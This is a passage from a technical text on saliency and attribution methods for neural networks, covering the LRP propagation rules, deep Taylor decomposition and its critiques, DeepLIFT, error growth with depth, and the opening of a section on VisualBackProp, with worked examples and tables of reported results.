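Here $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions, including the bias. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the z+ rule. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=-1$, the positive contributions share twice the unit's score and the negative ones share the negative of that score. Many later papers put the minus sign into the formula and call the same setting α2β1, which can confuse people comparing implementations.

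Applied to the layer above, the five rules give these scores:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Biases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 8 | −1 | 1 | 8 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 6.17 | −0.67 | 0.92 | 6.42 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 8 |
| z+ | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

The sum in the last row is wrong because the rule doubles unit B's positive share to 10, but B has no negative contributions to receive the −5 that should balance it. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, note that the literature on the αβ rule leaves implicit the condition that a unit has contributions of both signs. They repair the rule by switching to z+ at any unit without negative contributions, and to its negative counterpart at any unit without positive ones. The last row then becomes 8, −1, 1, with a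 sum of 8. This matches LRP-0, but only because the positive contributions to unit A happen to total twice A's value.

LRP-0 keeps the sign of every contribution and follows the network's local behaviour exactly, but in deep networks its maps look like noise. LRP-ε removes some of that noise. The z+ rule gives smooth maps without negative scores (provided the logit is positive), but these omit evidence against the class and, in deep networks, much of the information about which class the map explains. Deep Taylor decomposition gives the z+ rule a theoretical justification by deriving it from a separate linear approximation at each unit. LRP-γ allows a compromise between LRP-0 and z+.

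The αβ rule with α = 2 shows counter-evidence more strongly than z+, but its scores can grow as they propagate back to the input. Gibaru and Nyiri's bound on the total absolute score of the inputs grows by a factor of $|\alpha|+|\beta|$ per layer, which is 3 for this setting and 1 for z+. This is consistent with *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which reports that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

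### Rules for the pixel layer

The lowest layer needs separate treatment because pixels differ from hidden units. After a ReLU, a zero means that a feature is absent, but a black pixel can be evidence, and subtracting the average colour makes some inputs negative. The zB rule, also known as the box rule, uses the range of values a pixel can take. If $l$ is the lowest possible value and $h$ the highest, then

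$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l\,w_{ij}^+-h\,w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k\left(x_kw_{kj}-l\,w_{kj}^+-h\,w_{kj}^-\right)}\,R_j,$$

where $w^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The formula is simpler than it looks. Under a positive weight, a pixel earns credit for being brighter than the minimum. Under a negative weight, it earns credit for being darker than the maximum.

In the small network, the black pixel to the left of the brightest one always scored zero against a black baseline. If pixels range from 0 to 3, using LRP-0 in the head and zB at the pixels gives that black pixel 2.47, the same as its bright neighbour. That is sensible for an edge detector, but the scores no longer approximate the effect of turning pixels black.

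A cruder option is the flat rule, which ignores the weights and pixel values and divides each unit's score evenly over its receptive field. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019, *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*) note that shifting all pixel values by a constant does not affect this split. Using the flat rule in several of the lowest layers gives a coarser map, which may be easier to read. The rule is useless in a fully connected layer, where every unit receives every input, so an even split would give all inputs the same score.

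### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

In the small network, LRP-0 gave the two lit pixels scores of 9 and 2, the same as Gradient×Input. The two methods give the same scores for every network built from weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, and the proof takes one step per layer.

Write $g_j=\partial f/\partial a_j$ for the derivative of the logit with respect to the value of unit $j$, and suppose that $R_j=a_jg_j$ for every unit in some layer. This is true at the output, where the score is the logit itself and the derivative is 1. Now go one layer down. If the ReLU of unit $j$ is on, then $a_j=z_j$, and the unit sends input $i$ the amount

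$$\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j=\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_jg_j=a_i\,w_{ij}g_j.$$

The sum $z_j$ cancels. If the ReLU is off, the unit sends nothing, and the derivative through it is also zero. Adding over all units gives

$$R_i=a_i\sum_{j\ \text{on}}w_{ij}g_j=a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i},$$

because that sum is exactly how the backward pass computes a derivative. At a max-pooling step, the winning position has the same value as the pooled unit and receives both its whole score and its whole derivative, so the relation survives there too. At the pixels it reads $R_i=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

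The proof allows nonzero biases as long as each bias keeps its own share of the relevance. For an active unit, that share is $b_jg_j$. Adding these shares over the whole network gives the bias term that Gradient×Input omits, which is −4 in the small network.

The cancellation depends on the ReLU, whose output is either zero or equal to its input. For a smooth activation function, the ratio of output to input differs from the slope, so the two methods give different results. Their results also differ if a bias's share of the relevance is divided among the other inputs, or if ε is large enough to have a noticeable effect.

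Everything that holds for Gradient×Input therefore holds for LRP-0 in such networks, including the errors that biases cause. If the two methods agree on a ReLU network, this confirms only that the software works.

### Different rules at different depths

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Current practice is to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output, the αβ or z+ rule in the convolutional layers, and the flat or zB rule at the pixels. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) presents the choice of rule at each layer as a way to improve the explanation.

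The reasons for choosing a rule differ by depth. Near the output, units feed several classes through weights of different signs, so a rule that drops the negative weights gives nearly the same relevance scores for every class. LRP-0 and LRP-ε preserve the differences. In the convolutional layers, the main problem is shattered gradients, meaning that the derivative of a deep ReLU network changes so erratically from one input to the next that it resembles noise. LRP-0 has the same problem, while the αβ and z+ rules are much steadier. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show both effects on a picture of a dog and a cat. When the αβ rule is used in the upper layers, the maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlight the same areas. When it is used only in the lower layers, each map highlights the correct animal, without the noise of LRP-0.

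They also tested the mixture on a large scale, because until then the evidence for it had come from looking at maps. They used a trained CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and the deeper VGG-16, also trained, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. People had drawn boxes around the objects in both sets. They measured the share of all positive scores that fell inside the box of the correct class. A weighted version multiplied this share by the ratio of image area to box area, so that small objects counted for more and a completely even map scored 1.

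| Method | CaffeNet, share | CaffeNet, weighted | VGG-16, share | VGG-16, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed rules (α = 2, flat at the pixels) | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| z+ throughout | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 1.943 | 0.710 | 1.640 |
| Even map | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that also zeroes negative values during the backward pass. The mixture performs best in every column, but its margin varies widely by setting. On VGG-16, its unweighted lead over guided backpropagation is 0.004, and most of the benefit comes from small objects. For objects that fill at most a quarter of the image, the mixture puts 39.7% of the positive scores inside the box, compared with 30.6% for z+ and 23.6% for LRP-0.

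LRP-0 performs better than z+ on CaffeNet but worse on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the weakness of LRP-0 to depth, since gradient shattering worsens with more layers and VGG-16 has 21 by their count, compared with 13 for CaffeNet. They attribute the weakness of z+ on the PASCAL images to the fact that many of these images show objects of several classes, and z+ highlights all of them. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them because it changed the network and the images together. The finer settings mattered less than mixing rules. On CaffeNet with α = 1, for example, adding the flat rule at the pixels lowered the weighted score slightly, from 2.664 to 2.598.

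The measure assumes that the networks rely on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by replacing either the object or the background with the average colour, and replacing the object lowered the logit more on average. For an image where the network relied on the background, though, the measure would penalise a correct map. Their results support mixed rules for locating objects with networks of this kind, but are weaker evidence that the scores reflect what the network used.

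Whatever mixture of rules is used, the sign of the logit should be checked before the backward pass. LRP propagates the logit's value backward, so a negative logit reverses the sign of every relevance score, and a z+ map that should show evidence for the class comes out entirely negative.

### Derivation from an entropy principle

Practitioners developed most of these rules by trial and judgement. Two papers from 2026 derive them from more general principles, and each interprets the scores differently.

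Gibaru and Nyiri treat the scores as a flow. The logit enters at the output and runs down the network's connections to the pixels and biases. At every hidden unit, the amount flowing in must equal the amount flowing out, as with current in an electrical circuit. Many flows satisfy this condition. To pick one, they use the forward pass to assign each connection a reference value, then measure how far each unit's split departs from the reference proportions. Their measure is relative entropy, which is zero if two sets of proportions are identical and grows as they diverge.

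Exactly one conserving flow has a relative entropy of zero, as long as the reference numbers entering each unit do not cancel out. In this flow, every unit divides its score in the reference proportions. The flow is the z+ rule if the reference is the set of positive contributions, and the αβ rule if the reference weights the positive and negative contributions separately. Using the signed contributions themselves as the reference gives LRP-0, but this requires an extended definition of entropy because ordinary proportions cannot be negative.

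The theorem unifies the rules but gives no basis for ranking them. The minimum is zero for every valid reference, so each rule exactly solves the problem defined by its own reference, and choosing a rule amounts to choosing a reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the principle does not select a reference or guarantee that the resulting map is faithful.

Their analysis of stability has more practical value. In the earlier example, a unit receives 6 and −5.99. If the logit rises by $g$ for each increase of 1 in the unit's output, the unit's score is $0.01g$, and LRP-0 assigns $6g$ to one input and $-5.99g$ to the other. If a tiny change to the image pushes the sum below zero, the ReLU switches off and both scores drop to zero. Under z+, the first input's score would fall by only $0.01g$. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that an LRP-0 map can jump in this way whenever a single ReLU switches, while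 a z+ map changes continuously. Under every rule, the map can jump when the maximum in a max-pooling step moves to a different position, because the whole score moves with it.

In a test on VGG-16, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 was added to 40 photographs. The noise hardly affected the logit, but it switched a median of 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs and changed the winner in a median of 2,785 pooling windows. The LRP-0 map moved by 1.5%, the z+ map by 0.06%, the repaired αβ map with α = 2 by 0.073%, and a version whose α varies with each unit's activity by 0.11%. A reader would not see a 1.5% shift, but the noise was far smaller than the unavoidable noise of any camera.

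A second experiment, on 200 photographs, compared the maps themselves:

| | LRP-0 | z+ | Repaired αβ (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the logit absorbed by biases | 92% | 16% | 32% |
| Share of negative scores in the map | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Patch-blurring score | 0.053 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Seconds per image | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The patch-blurring score is the area between two curves, one produced by blurring patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the highest-scored to the lowest, and the other by blurring them in the reverse order. A random map scored −0.001, so LRP-0 was barely better than chance at ranking patches. Its positive and negative scores alternate from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within a patch. This is a serious weakness of LRP-0, and therefore of Gradient×Input, for finding important regions in a network like VGG-16.

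The entropy principle also led Gibaru and Nyiri to a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the whole flow with the reference connection by connection instead of unit by unit. In its basic form it scored 0.329 on the blurring test and took 22 seconds per image. A drawback is that multiplying a hidden unit's value by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes the Sinkhorn map, even though it leaves the network's function and the z+ map unchanged.

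### Derivation from a two-player game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a two-player game. A token starts at the output and moves from unit to unit toward the input. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or moves the token to one of the unit's inputs. Moving along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's score is the weighted number of times the token arrives there on the first player's turn, minus the weighted number of times it arrives on the opponent's turn.

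The first theorem covers a version of the game in which the network's weights determine where the token goes, and the players decide only whether to stop. If both play optimally, they continue through units whose ReLU is on and stop at the others, and the difference in arrivals equals the gradient. In the small network, for example, the black pixel to the left of the brightest one had a derivative of −3. Two routes lead to it from the logit, with weights 2 × (−1) and 1 × (−1). Each contains one negative weight, so the token always arrives on the opponent's turn, with a total weight of 3, and the score is 0 − 3 = −3.

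In the second version, the players also choose the route, and a bonus for unpredictable choices keeps them from always taking the best one. At one size of the bonus, they choose each input with a probability proportional to its contribution. The scores multiplied by the logit then equal those of the αβ rule in a ReLU network, by the second theorem. This gives the general αβ rule a mathematical model, which deep Taylor decomposition had provided only for z+. The constant ε corresponds to an option to leave the game for a fixed payoff, which players are more likely to take at units with little evidence.

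Changing the game gives new propagation rules; a smaller bonus, for example, concentrates the token on the strongest routes and sharpens the map. After tuning on separate images, rules of this kind located objects better than the best standard LRP rule on two convolutional networks, clearly on VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613) and narrowly on ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711). The standard rules LRP-ε (on VGG-16) and LRP-γ (on ResNet-50) did better when the test measured how much the output fell after the highest-scored pixels were altered. A sharper map can omit evidence outside the object that the network used, so a good localisation score is a poor reason to choose a rule for finding shortcuts.

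*Playing the Network Backward* calls its results representation theorems and accepts that other games could describe the same network. Neither that paper nor Gibaru and Nyiri's proves that a score equals the effect of removing an input, and the layer with units A and B is a counterexample to any such general theorem for LRP-0 or z+. Setting the first input to zero switches unit A off and lowers the logit from 8 to 3, an effect of 5. Setting the second input to zero raises the logit to 9, an effect of −1. LRP-0 gives 8 and −1, so it is correct only for the second input, while z+ gives 5 and 1, so it is correct only for the first. LRP-0 assigns the first input 6 points through unit A, although switching that unit off removes only 3. The z+ rule limits this share to 3 but ignores the second input's negative effect on unit A. The z+ scores also differ from the removal effects in the small network,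 where the lit pixels score 5.69 and 1.31 but removing them has effects of 8 and 2.

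## Where the layer-by-layer approximation goes wrong

The z+ rule ignored the second input's negative effect on unit A, yet it has a formal derivation. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives it from calculus by treating each step of the backward pass as a small approximation problem. The derivation holds for a single ReLU layer, but most of the problems arise when the same argument is applied to many layers.

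### Expanding around a root point

A Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby point. To explain a positive output $f(x)$, Montavon and colleagues expand around a root point $\tilde x$, an input where the output is zero:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i)+\varepsilon.$$

Each term of the sum is one pixel's score, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear approximation. A good root point resembles the image but lacks the object, like a street photograph with one building blurred out.

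Searching for a root point of a whole network is slow and can fail. The nearest root may also be too close to the image for the difference to be interpretable, and a deep network's gradients are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. It treats a unit's score as a function of the units in the layer below, finds a root point of that function, and passes the terms of the expansion down as the new scores.

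Suppose the output is the sum of the units in one ReLU layer, so that each unit's score is its own value:

$$R_j=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i a_iw_{ij}+b_j\Bigr).$$

If the unit is on, start at the actual inputs and subtract a growing multiple of some direction $v$ until the weighted sum reaches zero. The slope with respect to input $i$ is $w_{ij}$ all the way, so the input receives

$$w_{ij}(a_i-\tilde a_i)=\frac{v_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k v_kw_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

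The choice of direction determines the rule. The direction for z+ shrinks only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value. Then $v_iw_{ij}$ is the positive contribution $z_{ij}^+$, and the formula is the z+ rule without a bias term. If the bias is zero or negative, the sum reaches zero before any input becomes negative, so the ReLUs below could have produced the root point.

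Unit A from the previous section has inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 3 and −2, a bias of −1 and a value of 3. Three directions give three different splits:

| Direction | Root point | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink positively weighted inputs (z+) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Shrink all inputs toward zero (LRP-0, with the bias's share divided among the inputs) | (0.5, 0.25) | 4.5 | −1.5 |
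| Take the shortest way to a root (w² rule) | (1.31, 1.46) | 2.08 | 0.92 |

The scores in every row add up to 3, and every row is an exact expansion because the unit is linear between the input and each root point. Yet the second input's score is zero, negative or positive depending on the direction of the root point. The w² rule, which splits a score in proportion to the squared weights, gives this input a positive score because its value is lower than at the nearest root. Taylor's theorem is no basis for preferring one row to another.

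### From one ReLU to many layers

The first problem is that a unit with a positive bias can lack a usable root point. Unit B has a bias of 2 and positive weights, so its value stays above zero for all non-negative inputs. Montavon and colleagues exclude positive biases from the theory. When they explain existing networks, they treat a positive bias as an extra unit that receives a share of the score. They also skip normalisation layers in the backward pass.

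A larger approximation enters one layer further down, where a unit's score no longer equals its value. If the layer above used the z+ rule and there is no pooling, the score of unit $k$ is

$$R_k=a_k\,c_k,\qquad c_k=\sum_l\frac{w_{kl}^+\,R_l}{\sum_{k'}a_{k'}w_{k'l}^+}.$$

The factor $c_k$ depends on the unit's own value, on its neighbours and on every score above. Montavon and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak and treat the factor as constant. (With pooling, they do the same for a second factor, which relates the pooled value to the sum of its inputs.) The score is then a ReLU multiplied by a constant that cancels, so the one-layer derivation applies at every depth.

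The threshold function from earlier illustrates the error. Let two hidden units with the value 1 feed $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$. The z+ rule gives each unit 0.5, so the factor $c_1$ is 0.5. But while the output is positive, $c_1=1-1/(a_1+a_2)$, which falls to 0 as $a_1$ falls to 0 with $a_2$ fixed at 1. The slope of the first unit's score is 0.75 at the actual values and 0 at the root point, but the derivation uses 0.5 for both. Conservation still holds because the shares add up to the output whatever the factor is, so checking the sum will not reveal the problem.

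The derivation also assumes the z+ rule in every layer except the lowest, so it doesn't cover the mixtures of rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues found to work best.

As an alternative to the constant factor, Montavon and colleagues train a small model to predict each unit's score from the units below, then expand that model. The error is then the gap between predicted and actual scores. Both versions produced maps of similar quality on a two-layer network trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit. This mildly supports the constant factor, though only for a small network.

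Their formal criteria for a correct map, that it be conservative and have no negative scores, are weaker support. The z+ rule meets both by construction, but they acknowledge that a map assigning the whole output to the first pixel of every image also meets them.

### Which root points are valid

Sixt and Landgraf examined whether the argument holds in a deep network. The expansion has a bounded error only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, and that region is often tiny. Expanding layer by layer seems to avoid this restriction, since each step involves only a simple function.

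At every layer, the region in which a root point can be chosen is provably no larger than the linear region of the network above it. The score at the top is the logit, so a root point for the top layer must stay within the logit's own linear region. The same restriction then applies to the scores at each lower layer, down to the pixels. Excluding positive biases doesn't remove the restriction either. It makes the output zero when the input is zero, but the threshold function has slope 0 there and slope 1 at the image, so the two points are in different linear regions.

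Now suppose that every root point does lie in the right region. A unit's score is a sum of terms of the form $g\,(a_i-\tilde a_i)$, where $g$ is a slope from the layer above. Continuing downward requires the slope of this score in turn. Inside a linear region $g$ is constant, so only the bracket changes. If the root point stays fixed when the input moves a little, the bracket changes exactly as fast as $a_i$, and the layer below receives the ordinary derivative. Repeating this down to the pixels gives, for each pixel,

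$$R_i(x)=R_i(\tilde x)+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

When the root points are locally constant, deep Taylor decomposition gives Gradient×Input, with the input measured from the root point instead of from black, plus a leftover term. It therefore depends on the same noisy gradient it was supposed to improve on.

The root point of the z+ rule moves with the input, and the scores depend on the rate at which it moves, which the theory does not limit. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points can justify virtually any saliency map.

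For example, suppose a network copies two pixels, with values 3 and 1, into hidden units $a_1$ and $a_2$ and adds them to get 4. One possible root point for the hidden layer is $(a_1-a_2,\ a_2/2)$, here (2, 0.5), which is in the same linear region as (3, 1). The two units' scores are then $a_2$ and $a_2/2$, so neither depends on the first pixel. Expanding these scores around an image whose second pixel is 0 gives the first pixel a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.5, although the first pixel supplied three quarters of the output.

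Montavon and colleagues would reject this root point because the output is not zero there. Their extra condition rules out the most arbitrary choices, but all three splits of unit A satisfy it at the level of a single unit, so it does not determine even the sign of a score.

Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer then adds a higher-order derivative, up to order $n$ in a network with $n$ layers. Nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

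They also tested the rules on a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU units that had random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they computed the root points that each rule implies and compared the gradient there with the gradient at the input. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases, so at least 61.3% of the root points were outside the input's region. The share could be higher because two separate regions can have the same gradient. In 13.85% of cases, the root point gave exactly the same output as the input. LRP-0, the w² rule and z+ also fell short of the 100% gradient match that the theory requires.

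The test used one untrained network, which is enough to refute a guarantee but not to show how wrong the maps of a trained classifier are. It also did not compare any scores with a reference quantity. Sixt and Landgraf plausibly expect deeper networks, which have many more regions, to do worse.

### What remains of the theory

LRP's developers could respond with the practical advice from their 2019 overview, which is to inspect the layers of the network and ask the people who will read the maps which kind of explanation they understand best. The theory then supplies candidate rules, and tests determine whether the maps can be trusted. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the stronger claim that LRP is trustworthy partly because of its theoretical underpinning. Sixt and Landgraf quote that claim from a 2022 overview co-written by LRP co-developer Wojciech Samek.

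Other researchers have tried to repair the framework. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) accepts that root points can leave the linear region and uses gradient descent to learn better ones under constraints. It reports significantly better explanations for a range of classifiers. *AttnLRP* (2024) derives new rules for the attention layers of transformers within the same framework and reports that they outperform earlier methods. Such results support the rules themselves, but a rule can perform well even if its derivation has a gap.

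The z+ rule does not depend on root points, since it can also be derived without them, from entropy or from a two-player game.

### Finite differences instead of slopes

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced, avoids root points by fixing the comparison in advance. The user picks a reference input, which plays the role of the baseline, and runs it through the network. Every unit then has a reference activation, its value on that input. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between a unit's actual value and its reference activation. DeepLIFT divides the output's difference among the inputs so that

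$$\sum_i C_i=\Delta f.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the summation-to-delta property, and at the pixels it is the same as completeness. The backward pass carries multipliers, each a contribution divided by the difference that caused it. These combine like derivatives, multiplying along a path and adding across paths, so the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

At a weighted sum the multiplier is the weight. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels and never receives a score. At a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, the Rescale rule uses

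$$m=\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z},$$

the average slope between the reference and the actual input. If $\Delta z$ is close to zero, the derivative takes its place to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

For the saturating function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, with both pixels at 1 and a black reference, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, or −1/−2 = 0.5. Each pixel contributes −1 to the ReLU's input and therefore −0.5 to its output, which the minus sign in front of the ReLU turns into +0.5. The two scores add up to the full change of 1, whereas Gradient×Input gave a blank map. The pixel scores for the threshold function are also 0.5 and 0.5.

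DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also removes sudden jumps in the scores. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, Gradient×Input gives both the input and the bias a score of zero when $x$ is just below 10, but at $x=10.1$ it assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. Rescale assigns the input 0.1 at that point, which is the whole output.

On the small network with the vertical stroke, Rescale gives the lit pixels 6.5 and 1.5, exactly their integrated gradients. The two methods agree on any network with a single layer of ReLUs between weighted sums. As the pixels move in a straight line from the baseline to the image, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the ReLU's average slope along that line is $\Delta h/\Delta z$.

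With a second layer, the two methods no longer match, because integrated gradients average the product of the slopes along the path, while Rescale multiplies the average slopes of the separate layers. An example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h+x_2-1)$ with $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$, at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$. Both ReLUs are on together for a third of the path from black, so the average product of their slopes is ⅓, but Rescale multiplies ½ by ½ and gets ¼. Integrated gradients therefore assign 0.67 to $x_1$ and 0.33 to $x_2$, while Rescale assigns 0.5 to each. The Shapley values also happen to be 0.5 each.

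### Where DeepLIFT departs from Shapley values

Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. The gap is modest for the small network, whose Shapley values are 7 and 1. It is much wider for $\min(x_1,x_2)$, written as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with pixels of 1 and 3. The ReLU outputs 0 at both the image and the black reference, so Rescale passes no contribution through it. The first pixel gets 1 and the second gets 0, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each, so each score is off by half the output.

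The RevealCancel rule addresses this by separating the positive and negative contributions to a ReLU. Let $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ be their totals, $z^0$ the reference input to the ReLU, and $r$ the ReLU function. The positive group receives

$$\Delta h^+=\tfrac12\bigl[r(z^0+\Delta^+)-r(z^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[r(z^0+\Delta^-+\Delta^+)-r(z^0+\Delta^-)\bigr],$$

which is its effect when it arrives first, averaged with its effect when it arrives second. The negative group receives the corresponding amount with the roles exchanged. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players. In the minimum function, the groups are +1 and −3 and receive 0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting the ReLU from $x_1$ leaves 0.5 for each pixel, which is correct.

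RevealCancel's improvement is limited because it treats each group as one player. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the two DeepLIFT rules differ in how they distribute interactions between the positive and negative groups. Within a group, RevealCancel follows the same principle as integrated gradients. In the small network, both lit pixels contribute positively, so RevealCancel still gives 6.5 and 1.5 instead of 7 and 1.

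RevealCancel can also add noise. A ReLU that stays off may be hiding a meaningful cancellation, as in the minimum function, or it may only be filtering out weak signals, and RevealCancel assigns scores through it in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues saw both situations in a test with artificial DNA sequences, where a network had to detect two short patterns separately and together. For the output "both present", Gradient×Input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally gave a strong match to one of the patterns a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, and keeping Rescale in the convolutional layers reduced the noise.

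Another experiment compared methods on handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel chose the most effective pixels, and replacing it with Rescale made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as Gradient×Input, which suggests that saturation and thresholds matter little for that network. These experiments are evidence that the scores are useful, but they do not measure how far the scores are from Shapley values.

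Max pooling remains a weak point of DeepLIFT, and Shrikumar and colleagues list it as an open question. They pass scores through the maximum as a gradient would, to the unit with the largest value. Suppose two pooled units have reference values of 1 and 0 and actual values of 0 and 3. The maximum rises by 2, but the second unit, which receives the score, rises by 3, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the maximum. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that DeepLIFT's maps still depend on the weights of the later layers, which is an advantage over most modified backward passes.

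### How errors grow with depth

Layer-wise methods multiply by a factor at each layer, so a moderate error per layer can become very large. In a chain where every layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$, an input of 1 produces 1 at every depth and an input of 0 produces 0. Changing the input from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the output by 1. But the derivative doubles with each layer, so after ten layers Gradient×Input and LRP-0 give the input a score of 1,024, and the biases account for the remaining −1,023. Rescale has a multiplier of 1 in every layer, so it gives the correct score of 1, as does z+.

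Errors can also compound in a network without biases. Let each layer have two units, and let each unit take twice the value of its counterpart below minus the value of the other unit, followed by a ReLU. If both inputs are 1, every unit in every layer is 1. The scores for the first unit of the top layer, with the first input's score before the second's, are as follows:

| Layers | Effect of removal | Shapley value, RevealCancel | LRP-0, Rescale | z+ |
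|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, −3 | 2.5, −1.5 | 5, −4 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −7 | 4.5, −3.5 | 14, −13 | 1, 0 |

Removing the second input switches off the second unit in the first layer. That unit then no longer reduces the first unit, whose value doubles at each layer and reaches 8 after three layers. LRP-0 and Rescale combine slopes as if all the units stayed on. Because the network has no biases, their scores still exactly match integrated gradients from black, and their error grows only relative to removal and Shapley values. RevealCancel matches the Shapley values at all three depths because the example is symmetric, but it would not match them in general.

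The z+ scores are the same at every depth, but the effect of removing the second input goes from −1 to −7 while its score stays at 0. Because the scores are conserved and non-negative, no single score can exceed the output, but the error has no such limit.

Both examples are extreme because the errors in every layer have the same direction, whereas in a trained network some errors cancel. The error is easy to measure on a real network by setting one hidden unit to zero, rerunning only the layers above it, and comparing the drop in the logit with the unit's score. Repeating this for a sample of units at several depths shows how the error grows, and roughly how far down the scores can be used to estimate the effect of removing a unit.

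## VisualBackProp: multiplying averaged activations back to the image

The propagation rules so far use the trained weights to decide how much of a unit's score goes to each input. VisualBackProp leaves the weights out of the backward pass. It multiplies the feature maps of successive layers, so a pixel gets a high score if the units above it are active at every depth. Its developers, at NVIDIA, New York University and Google, wanted a tool for debugging steering networks that took less computation than the forward pass. They presented it at the robotics conference ICRA in 2018.

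VisualBackProp relies on the intuition that feature maps near the output contain little that is irrelevant to the decision, although they are coarse. Feature maps near the image have finer detail, but much of it is irrelevant. Multiplying the two keeps the fine detail only where the deep layers are also active.

### The algorithm on a small grid

The method starts from the feature maps that the forward pass has already produced, after each ReLU.

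1. Average the feature maps of each convolutional layer, position by position, so that every layer has a single grid.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid below it. Each value goes to every position that its filter covered, and overlapping copies add up. This is a deconvolution with all weights set to 1 and all biases to 0.
3. Multiply the enlarged grid by the averaged grid of the lower layer, position by position.
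4. Repeat down to the first layer, enlarge once more to the size of the image, and scale the result to the range from 0 to 1.

The small network needs a second convolution to show the multiplication, so we replace its max pooling with a two-by-two filter with a stride of two, weights of 1 and no bias. The output happens to be the same, with 3 and 2 in the left column, so the logit is still 7. Each layer has only one feature map, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

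```
layer 2    enlarged    times layer 1    enlarged to image

3 0        3 3 0 0     0 0 0 0          0  0  0  0  0
2 0        3 3 0 0     0 9 0 0          0  9  9  0  0
           2 2 0 0     0 4 0 0          0 13 13  0  0
           2 2 0 0     0 0 0 0          0  4  4  0  0

0  0  0  0  0
```

The brightest pixel and the black pixel to its left both score 13, although their derivatives were +3 and −3. Like a map of absolute derivatives, this map shows the edge but not the signs of the derivatives.

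The six pixels with a score above zero are the same six whose derivative was not zero. Part of this agreement holds in general. In a plain stack of convolutions and ReLUs, a score of exactly zero means that every route from the pixel to the last convolutional layer passes through an inactive unit, so the derivative of every output with respect to that pixel is also zero. A score close to zero does not guarantee a zero derivative, and exact zeros are rare in a large network because a position's average is zero only if every filter in the layer is inactive there.

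### The network as a flow

*VisualBackProp* justifies the method by treating the network as a flow through a graph. Each pixel's value flows along its connections to the first layer, and each connection multiplies the flow by its weight. A unit passes on the total it receives minus a fixed loss, which is the negative of its bias, or passes on nothing if the loss is larger than the total.

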